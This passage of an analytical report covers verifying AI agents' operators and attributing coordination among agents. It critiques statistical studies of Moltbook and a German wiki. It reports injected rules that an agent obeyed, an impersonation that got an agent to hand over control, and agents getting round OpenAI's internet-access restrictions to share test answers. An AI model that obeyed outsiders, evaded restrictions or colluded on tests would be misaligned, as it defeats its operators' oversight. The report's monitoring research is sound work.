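1. The company that provides the agent creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address.
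2. Whenever the agent sends a request to a website, its software uses the private key to sign some details of the request. These include the name of the site, the time the signature expires and the web address of the public key.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature against it.
4. If they match, the website can record, limit or block requests under that web address.

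The identifier is the web address, so a company can replace an old key without rebuilding its reputation. A website can recognise a visitor it has dealt with before, even if the two have never made any arrangement. This identifier is more reliable than a self-chosen name or a network address.

A valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed those details. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether it has permission to make the request. An address might represent one person's agent or a developer's entire service with millions of users. If websites block an address, the agent can set up another. The design is meant for honest agents that want websites to recognise them, so it does little against a Sybil attack.

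Anyone who uses signatures as evidence should also check what they cover. At minimum, a signature covers little more than the website's name. Someone who intercepts a request signed this way can reuse the signature on a different message to the same site until it expires, and the recommended limit is 24 hours. An agent can include a fingerprint of its message in what it signs, but the draft doesn't require this, so a forum could hold a validly signed request for a post whose text nobody signed.

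### Delegation and registries

A delegation credential shows whether an agent may act for a particular person, which a signed request does not show. Many websites already use a standard called OAuth to give one program access to another without sharing a password. OpenID Connect, which the OpenID Foundation maintains, builds on OAuth to confirm who has logged in.

Suppose a woman wants her agent to buy train tickets. She logs in to the ticket site and approves a specific permission, such as spending up to 200 euros this week. The site gives the agent a token that stands for this permission. The agent sends the token with each request, and the site checks it before selling a ticket. She can cancel the token at any time. The token should identify both the woman and the agent, so that anyone reading the site's log can tell the agent's purchases from her own.

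Delegation becomes harder to trace when agents start other agents. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent can call copies of itself to do part of a job, and that in 2024 there was no method to detect this. If the woman's agent gives its token to ten helpers, they will all appear as one agent to the ticket site. It would be better to give each helper its own, narrower token, such as one that lets it search for trains but not pay.

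A token also can't show where an agent's instructions came from. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, an agent saved a link to a set of rules that someone other than its owner could edit. That person later added new rules, and the agent followed some of them, including by removing people from the chat server. Delegation credentials would have shown that the agent was using its owner's permissions, but not that another person had written the rules. Shapira and colleagues consider this a basic weakness of language models, which receive instructions and other information as the same kind of text.

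Registries are meant to give websites information about unfamiliar agents. In the IETF's draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), an agent's provider publishes a "card" with the agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and public keys. Unless the registry checks these entries, they are only the provider's claims.

All of this work was still unfinished in late 2026. The signing design became a working-group draft in September and could still change. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing, reports that NIST's concept paper drew over 600 formal responses. But according to the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST was still inviting comments and had not committed to a demonstration. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term the page now mostly uses instead of AI.) Reid and colleagues also list agent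 identity standards among the missing pieces their proposed controls depend on.

Meunier and Major allow for an older signature format that is still in use, so some agents already sign their requests, but this doesn't show how many. On Moltbook, about 7% of registered agents had a verified link to a human in October. That link relies on an email address and an X account, and one person can have several of each.

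### Messages without their history

Agents can misjudge each other even when every identifier is correct, because they lack shared context, the background that a sender and a reader both need to understand a message the same way. In Anthropic's code-migration experiment, the agents mistook each other for saboteurs because none of them knew the others' instructions. With verified names, they would have known whose agents they were dealing with, but not that those agents had conflicting jobs.

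Context also affects whether an agent can recognise its own operator. Shapira and colleagues describe a researcher who changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the two had already talked, the agent noticed that the account number was wrong and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, without the earlier conversation, it accepted the name and let him delete its files and take over its administration. Putting the owner's account number in the agent's permanent instructions would probably have helped, but only on that chat service.

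Another agent mistook its own earlier posts in a shared channel for those of a second copy of itself, and began to publish its own source code for comparison. The confusion lasted about six minutes. A different agent in the channel worked out what was happening but did not step in.

Agents sometimes share so much context that they repeat each other's mistakes. Two agents received an email from someone who claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over his chat account. They rightly rejected the email, but they checked its claim by asking the chat account, where an impostor would also have answered. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as confirmation. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and relied on the same account, so their agreement added very little evidence.

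People outside a conversation can misread it too, even with a complete record of the messages, if they don't know what prompted the messages or what the words meant to the agents. The owner of two agents saw them replying to each other and shut one down to stop what looked like an endless loop, but a person had been joining in every few messages and prompting them to continue. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack at first mistook an agent's name for a phase of a project.

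These cases show that such mistakes happen, but not how often. The researchers were trying to make the agents fail and gave strangers access to them, against OpenClaw's security advice. Shapira and colleagues also describe several attempts at deception that the agents resisted.

Giving agents more shared context would prevent some misunderstandings, but it also gives them more ways to influence each other. The agent with the editable rules sent the link to another agent without being asked, which could have spread the outsider's influence to a second owner's machine. In another case, one agent warned a second about a researcher's suspicious requests, and the second said it would refuse them from then on. Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this decision in its memory files, so by the next day the agent might have lost all trace of the warning, even with the same account, model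 and owner.

### What a verified operator would change

When an agent's operator is verified, people know whom to contact. If the posts on the German wiki had carried a signature traceable to OpenAI, the moderator could have written to the company on 2 June instead of deleting pages for weeks. But the agents had found a way round OpenAI's restrictions on internet access, and requests sent that way might well have been unsigned.

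Knowing who operates an agent does not settle who is to blame for what it does. After one agent disabled its own email program to protect a stranger's secret, Shapira and colleagues asked whether the fault lay with the stranger, the owner who had not restricted access, the developers of the agent software or the company behind the model. A verified operator can still be required to stop the agent and hand over its logs while a court or regulator decides who is at fault.

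Verification is much less informative about influence. If the forty agents that applied the same faulty fix overnight have forty unrelated operators, one person probably didn't instruct them all, but copying and shared training both remain possible. If one operator runs them all, a shared instruction becomes plausible, though some of the agents may still have copied others. Either way, an investigator would need to know what each agent had read before it acted.

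### The case for pseudonyms

A pseudonym, a lasting name that does not reveal who is behind it, is enough for many purposes. A forum can limit or ban a pseudonymous agent, and other agents can learn whether its advice is reliable. Researchers can follow what the agent reads and writes over several months without knowing who operates it.

There are good reasons to keep operators' names out of the record. An agent that looks up symptoms or contacts a journalist reveals a lot about the person it works for. Any list that connects agents to people can leak. The exposed database that Wiz found contained agents' private messages and 35,000 email addresses that were meant to stay private. And if websites admit only agents with approved identities, whoever approves those identities gains power over who can use the web.

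*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that offers more anonymity than pseudonyms. A website could admit wanted agents and limit how many requests they make without tying a request to a particular sender. That would be enough to protect a server from overload, but it would be little use for studying influence, because an investigator could not tell which requests came from the same agent.

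Pseudonyms can also limit Sybil attacks if a trusted body gives each operator only one per platform. The body would have to check that applicants are different people, as Douceur's argument implies, but the platform would never learn their names. But if each operator had a different pseudonym on each platform, only the issuing body could connect what an agent read on a forum with what it later did in a code repository. It could do this for an investigator without naming the operator, though it would have to keep a list much like the one that Moltbook exposed.

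## Attributing coordination from traces

Suppose agent A recommends a faulty fix on a forum and agent B recommends it an hour later. B may have copied A, or the two may share a model. It is also possible that a software update caused the same error for both operators that morning, and that the fix is what most agents would try first. The forum's public record would be the same in all three cases, even if it named every agent's operator.

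Anyone who wants to stop the fix from spreading needs to know which explanation is right, because deleting A's post helps only if other agents are copying it. If the model is the cause, its developer has to change the model.

Social scientists have worked on this problem for decades, because classmates, neighbours and friends also behave alike for several reasons at once.

### The reflection problem

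Manski (1993) asked in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* whether a researcher who sees only how people behave can tell if a group's average behaviour influences its members. He called this the reflection problem. The members' own behaviour makes up the average, so the average moves with them like a mirror image whether or not they respond to it.

A simple version of the model shows the difficulty. Suppose every agent in a group skips tests at the rate

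y = βm + c

where m is the group's average rate, β is the strength of the group's influence, and c is the part that comes from the agents' shared model and instructions. Averaging over the group gives m = βm + c, so m = c/(1 − β). If the group has no influence (β = 0) and c is 6%, the average is 6%. If β is 0.5 and c is 3%, the average is also 6%. Watching this group for longer would not help, but changing something would. If the developer lowered c by one percentage point, the average would fall by one point without influence and by two points with it.

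Comparing several groups helps only under certain conditions. Manski's (1991) working paper of the same title shows that a researcher using a linear model like this one cannot measure the group's influence if group membership completely determines the members' relevant traits or is unrelated to them. If all the agents on each forum run on the same AI model, and each forum uses a different one, the researcher cannot separate the effect of the forum from that of the AI model. If every forum has the same mix of AI models, the averages don't differ, so there is nothing to compare.

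Manski also found that researchers cannot work out from behaviour alone which group each person responds to. An agent on Moltbook might respond to the whole feed, to one submolt or to three accounts it follows. Economists have since found ways to estimate influence in many models of this kind, but these methods usually rely on knowing who is connected to whom or on randomly assigned groups.

### Influence and similarity in networks

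Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, looked at links between individuals instead of group averages. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties. Their example is the question parents ask, "If your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian, the child being asked, might say yes because Joey inspires him, because they became friends through a shared love of thrills, or because both are standing on a collapsing bridge.

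Timing alone cannot establish that one agent influenced another. If Joey and Ian are friends, Joey's past behaviour is a clue to how much he likes thrills and, because friends tend to be similar, to how much Ian likes them. It can therefore help predict what Ian will do next. In the same way, agent A's posts can predict agent B's later posts even if B never reads them. Shalizi and Thomas prove that researchers cannot separate influence from hidden similarity in purely observational data without strong assumptions or measurements of the hidden traits.

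On Moltbook, B can follow A without A following back. If A influences B, A's past posts should predict B's posts better than B's past posts predict A's, but this asymmetry can also arise without influence. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks, each with 400 people who had no influence on each other. In about 77% of the networks, the difference was still in the direction that influence would produce, because people tended to name friends whose hidden trait was close to the middle of the range.

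The effects of influence can also be mistaken for the effects of a fixed trait. In another of their simulations, people copied the choices of randomly picked neighbours. A trait that had no effect on these choices came to predict them, because people with the same trait tended to be neighbours. Agents that run on the same model and visit the same submolts could pick up a phrase from each other, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the phrase came from the model.

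*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes homophily from a shared environment, in which connected people are exposed to the same conditions. It calls both problems nearly ubiquitous in social networks. The checklist that Moltbook's agents download is one such shared condition.

### Experiments, outages and reading records

Shalizi and Thomas show that researchers can measure influence if they can observe the traits that affect people's behaviour, or those that affect who connects to whom. This is rarely realistic for people, but much of what shapes an AI agent is stored in files, including its model, instructions and memory. Someone with all of these files could compare agents that differ only in what they have read, but outsiders seldom have any of them.

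A randomised experiment doesn't require this information. A forum could show A's post to 500 randomly chosen agents and hide it from 500 others. If 12% of the first group and 5% of the second then applied the fix, the difference would be about four standard errors. A shared model could not explain this difference, because chance decided which agents saw the post. If some agents passed the fix on to the group that could not see the post, the experiment would underestimate A's influence.

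Outages can serve as accidental experiments. While a forum is down, agents can't copy new posts from it, but their models stay the same. If agents in code repositories stop adopting a particular fix during the outage and start again afterwards, they were probably copying it from the forum. This comparison fails if the outage also changes something else, such as by prompting operators to check on their agents.

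Records of which agents read which posts are most useful for ruling out influence. An agent that applied a fix before opening a post describing it did not copy the fix from that post. But agents may open a post about slow tests because their own tests are already slow, so readers and non-readers could have differed before the post appeared. Comparing how much each group's behaviour changed after the post is therefore better than only comparing the two groups afterwards.

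Manski mentions people's own explanations as another source of evidence, and an agent's recorded reasoning is similar. It can confirm influence, but the lack of any mention proves little, because agents in the experiment with a shared store of notes rarely mentioned another party even when they had read another agent's entry.

### How many coincidences to expect

Some coincidences need no explanation, because a large population produces many by chance. A thousand agents form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. If each agent posts once a day at a random minute, each pair has a 1 in 1,440 chance of posting in the same minute, so on average about 347 pairs will do so each day.

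Suppose timers wake all the agents on the hour, and each agent posts at one of the day's 24 wake-ups. A pair then has a 1 in 24 chance of posting in the same minute, and about 20,800 pairs do so. That is 60 times as many as if each agent posted at a random minute of the day, although no agent has responded to another. If each agent keeps to the same hour, the same pairs will coincide every day, so even months of repeated coincidences would not be evidence of coordination.

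Busy hours also increase the number of shared minutes. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, found that 54.8% of posts in Moltbook's first 12 days fell within six hours of the day. Agents with this concentration of posts would produce at least 510 shared minutes if they posted at random minutes within each hour, and at least 30,600 if they posted on the hour.

A null model for posting times has to preserve the agents' schedules. One way is to shuffle each agent's posts between days but keep their times of day. This keeps coincidences caused by timers but breaks any link between a particular post and the responses to it.

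### Posting intervals on Moltbook

Li used the timing of posts to distinguish Moltbook agents that run by themselves from those whose operators prompt them by hand. The forum's initial instructions were for agents to check in at regular intervals of at least four hours, but a person can tell an agent to post at any time. Li therefore took regular posting as a sign of autonomy and irregular posting as a sign of human influence.

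Li used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. An account with four gaps of 4 hours scores 0. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average, but its standard deviation is about 5.2 hours, so it scores 1.3. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced, and the rest as ambiguous.

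Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in the first two weeks, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. The remaining accounts, 82% of the total, had posted too rarely to be scored.

An agent can post irregularly without human involvement, because it may wake on schedule and find nothing to say. If it posts with probability p each time it wakes, its expected score is about √(1 − p), and it must post at more than 75% of its wake-ups to count as autonomous. An agent that posts at one wake-up in five scores about 0.89, and over a short period it could easily score above 1.

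A change of schedule, such as Moltbook's switch to 30-minute visits in the middle of Li's study period, can have an even larger effect. An agent with 20 gaps of four hours followed by 100 gaps of half an hour would score 1.2 and count as human-influenced, even though it followed its schedule exactly. Regular posting doesn't prove autonomy either, since a person can write posts and publish them on a timer.

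### The outage as a test

Li's main check used an outage that began on 31 January, after the discovery of the security hole in Moltbook's database. When the site came back, operators had to log their agents in again. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that human-influenced agents returned first. But Li also writes that agents running on timers resumed before human operators did. The overall figure of 36.9% also differs from the 54.8% given elsewhere, though 87.7% is well above both.

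The more serious problem is that the outage itself affects the score. An agent that posts every four hours and has 20 gaps between posts, one of which is the 44-hour outage, scores about 1.5, well into the human-influenced range. Li mentions removing gaps of less than a second, but not the outage. If the outage was left in, accounts that posted both before and after it would tend to look irregular, while those that joined afterwards would not. The test may mainly show that most of the first accounts to post after the outage were old ones.

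The dates are also inconsistent. Li puts the outage between 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, which is about 68 hours, not 44. An end date of 2 February would give 44 hours. Price and colleagues counted 7,899 posts on 2 February, so the site was evidently running for at least part of that day. If Li's analysis used 3 February, as the description of the method suggests, its "first six hours" began a day late.

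Li also compared the timing scores with two other possible signs of human involvement: the content of posts, such as advertising, and the type of X account that owned the agent. Neither was related to timing. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.04 for both. Li concludes that the three signals capture different aspects of human influence, but it may equally be that some of them don't measure human influence at all. To find out, researchers would need accounts whose operators had disclosed how they ran them.

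The study's best-known claim is that people, not autonomous agents, were behind Moltbook's viral stories, such as agents claiming consciousness or founding a religion about crustaceans. Li traced six such themes to their first posts and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. However, only four of the six originators had a timing score. Since Li classed 15.3% of scored accounts as autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time. Li's other evidence is that most of the themes became much less common after the outage, but fading novelty could also explain the decline.

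### Four accounts and a third of the comments

Timing is much better evidence about Moltbook's four busiest commenters. They wrote 131,399 (32.4%) of the 405,707 comments that Li collected from the first ten days. Nearly all of their comments with a usable timestamp came on 5 February. On the 877 posts where at least two of the four commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and about 76% of the gaps were under a minute.

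On average, the four accounts commented about 12 minutes after a post appeared. If each had arrived independently after a random delay with that average, only about 8% of the gaps would have been under a minute, so the accounts were almost certainly not acting independently. Li argues that one person controlled all four, but several people running the same script on the same schedule could produce similar gaps. The text of the comments doesn't settle this, because comments from different accounts were about as similar to each other as comments from the same account, but were also more varied than those of ordinary accounts.

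Even if one person ran all four accounts, the accounts may not have coordinated in the sense of responding to each other. A script that goes through a list of posts, commenting from each account in turn, would leave the same traces.

Li presents the timing method as an answer to the Network Contagion Research Institute, which studied about 47,000 posts from Moltbook's first three days and, according to Li, called attribution between human and AI authors "fundamentally ambiguous". Price and colleagues similarly write that public traces alone cannot show how much of the activity came from human prompting. For ordinary accounts, the institute's view is better supported than Li's percentages. For the four commenters, the traces are strong evidence of automation and probably of a common operator, but they don't show whether a person or a model wrote the words.

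### A circular test on the German wiki

Shuffling data is a good way to build a null model, but a mistake in the set-up can guarantee a significant result. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) describes such a mistake in an analysis of the German wiki where OpenAI's agents had exchanged test answers. The analysis tested whether different agents edited the same page close together more often than chance would predict.

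Murtuza listed pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours and counted how many pairs had two different names. He then shuffled the names among the edits 2,000 times, repeating the count after each shuffle. In the real data, all 2,286,667 pairs had different names. No shuffle matched this, which gave a p-value of 0.0005, the smallest possible with 2,000 shuffles.

The result of the shuffle test was meaningless. The test counted pairs of edits with different names, but the program had already removed every pair with the same name. Suppose A edits a page twice and B then edits it once. Two of the three possible pairs have different names, and the program keeps only those, so the real count is two out of two. If a shuffle swaps B's name with the name on one of A's edits, one of the remaining pairs becomes A and A, and the count falls to one. Shuffling can lower the count but never raise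 it, so the test would indicate coordination whatever the agents had done. Murtuza noticed the mistake because the real count equaled the number of pairs.

In the corrected test, he listed the pairs before looking at the names. He included only the 606 names with at least five edits and left out eight pages that nearly every visitor edited, such as the front page. Including those eight pages would have raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513. They are a clear example of a shared setting, since agents can edit the same front page without responding to each other.

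Of the 27,162 pairs, 88.6% had different names, significantly less than in the shuffled data. Edits close together therefore came from the same name more often than expected by chance, the opposite of the first result.

Yet 4,320 edits, or 31.6% of a larger set of 13,692, contained language that agents used to relay information, such as "relay", "cohort" or a sign-off with a name. The two findings are compatible because the shuffling test does not use the content of the edits. An agent that updates a page of answers five times in an hour creates ten pairs of edits with the same name, while another agent that reads the page and uses an answer in its test creates none.

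The test also could barely detect coordination. If all 606 names were equally active, about 99.8% of shuffled pairs would have different names, so even if every real pair did, the result would be only 0.2 percentage points higher. Murtuza acknowledges that the test has limited power. Its result is good evidence that agents edited in bursts but hardly counts against coordination.

The 31.6% figure also has limits. Murtuza's first search used general words such as "message" and "reply" and found only 33 edits, so he made a new list from words the agents actually used. He checked 132 of the edits flagged using the new list, and all contained at least one of the more distinctive terms. This shows that the search matched the intended words, but not that any agent read or used the messages.

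The wiki's data also link 62 edits, made under 53 names, to the moderator's earlier deletion of the same page. Murtuza treats these as cases of agents persisting after a deletion. They may be, but the links show only that the edits came after the deletions. An agent could create a page with an obvious title without knowing that someone had deleted an earlier version.

All of these counts depend on the agents' self-chosen names, and there were too few usable network addresses to check whether each name belonged to one agent. The data therefore show only clustering by the same name, though Murtuza describes it as clustering by the same agent. The study is also a single-author preprint, which is another reason for some caution about the corrected figures.

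### Methods designed for human accounts

Researchers looking for coordinated human accounts on social media usually start with traces that unconnected people would rarely have in common, such as the same obscure link posted within seconds. They connect accounts that have such traces in common, give rarer traces more weight, and look for clusters unlikely to arise by chance.

Price and colleagues applied a similar idea to Moltbook by linking accounts that had posted in the same submolt. If k accounts had posted there, the submolt added 1/(k − 1) to the weight of the link between each pair. A shared submolt added 0.25 if five accounts had posted in it and 0.0002 if 5,000 had. Among the 100 most connected accounts, 14 that promoted the cryptocurrency Nano formed a tight cluster. One person may have created them all, but several Nano enthusiasts with separate agents could have produced the same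 cluster.

These methods work less well for agents, because agents that share a model often make the same unusual choice. Suppose one person in 10,000 would call a new branch of code "mvp-game-loop". If two people both use the name, the match multiplies the odds that one copied the other by about 10,000. But if 60% of the agents in Anthropic's game-building experiment would have chosen the name independently, a match between two of them multiplies those odds by only 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

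### Looking inside the models

Similar behaviour is weak evidence of coordination, so it might help to look inside the agents. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, propose a test that uses hidden states, the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. The test measures the mutual information between the hidden states of each pair of agents, the same quantity that Riedl's measure of synergy breaks into parts. It then looks for the division of the agents into two groups that are most weakly linked by this measure.

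Suppose four agents form two pairs, with mutual information of 0.5 within each pair and 0.1 between any two agents from different pairs. Separating the pairs cuts four weak links, which total 0.4. Any other division into two groups of two would cut both strong links and two weak ones, which total 1.2. The method would therefore report the two pairs as coalitions.

To compare the hidden-state method with behaviour-based methods, Berg and colleagues trained 12 small neural networks in three groups of four. Each network learned its group's rule without contact with the others. Networks in the same group chose the same action 98.4% of the time when given the same input, so methods that looked only at behaviour reported three coalitions that did not exist, while the hidden-state method correctly found none.

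However, the method succeeded only because the researchers gave each network its own random inputs while measuring the hidden states. Separate networks with unrelated inputs will have unrelated hidden states however they were trained, so this result was more or less guaranteed. When all the networks received the same inputs, the hidden states also showed the three false groups. Agents on a forum constantly read the same posts, so shared reading could easily look like a coalition under this method.

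Berg and colleagues also tested networks that earned rewards for choosing the same action as the rest of their group. The method mostly recovered those groups, and it tracked two networks that switched groups. But members of a group also received the same target in their input, which alone might have made their hidden states similar.

Berg and colleagues ran the language-model test on one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, rather than on separate agents. They gave it short texts about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, and treated the hidden states at the four names as if they belonged to four agents. The method found the teams described in the texts. When a text assigned people to teams but described them working with someone from the other team, the method followed the team labels every time. The test shows that the method can recover how a model represents a description of teams, but not that it can find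 agents working together.

Berg and colleagues recommend the method only for screening, to flag groups for closer study. Even screening requires access to every agent's hidden states. A developer could collect these for models on its own servers, but if the agents came from several companies, all the developers would have to cooperate.

### From "similar" to "directed by X"

Investigators can make claims of different strengths about a group of agents, and each needs different evidence.

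| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The agents acted alike | Traces of what they did |
| They acted more alike than chance would produce | A null model that includes their schedules, models and setting |
| One agent influenced another | An experiment, or proof that B had access to A's trace and a comparison with similar agents that did not |
| The agents coordinated | Evidence of influence, and that it made their actions fit together |
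| They agreed to act together | Messages that propose and accept a plan before the agents act on it |
| X directed them | Verified control by X, and instructions from X that called for the behaviour |

The timing of the four Moltbook commenters shows that they acted more alike than chance would produce. It also suggests a common operator, but only Moltbook's login records or the operator's own files could identify that operator. On the German wiki, the exchange about a tip that had worked is good evidence of coordination if the two names belonged to different agents. For the attack on Hugging Face, investigators had the messages in which agents requested and assigned work, so they could show that the agents had agreed on a plan.

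An investigator can prove that an operator directed its agents without proving that the agents coordinated, and agents can coordinate in ways their operator never asked for. OpenAI confirmed that it ran the agents on the German wiki, but that doesn't mean it told them to share answers there. An investigator would need the agents' instructions, which OpenAI holds, to show that it told them to.
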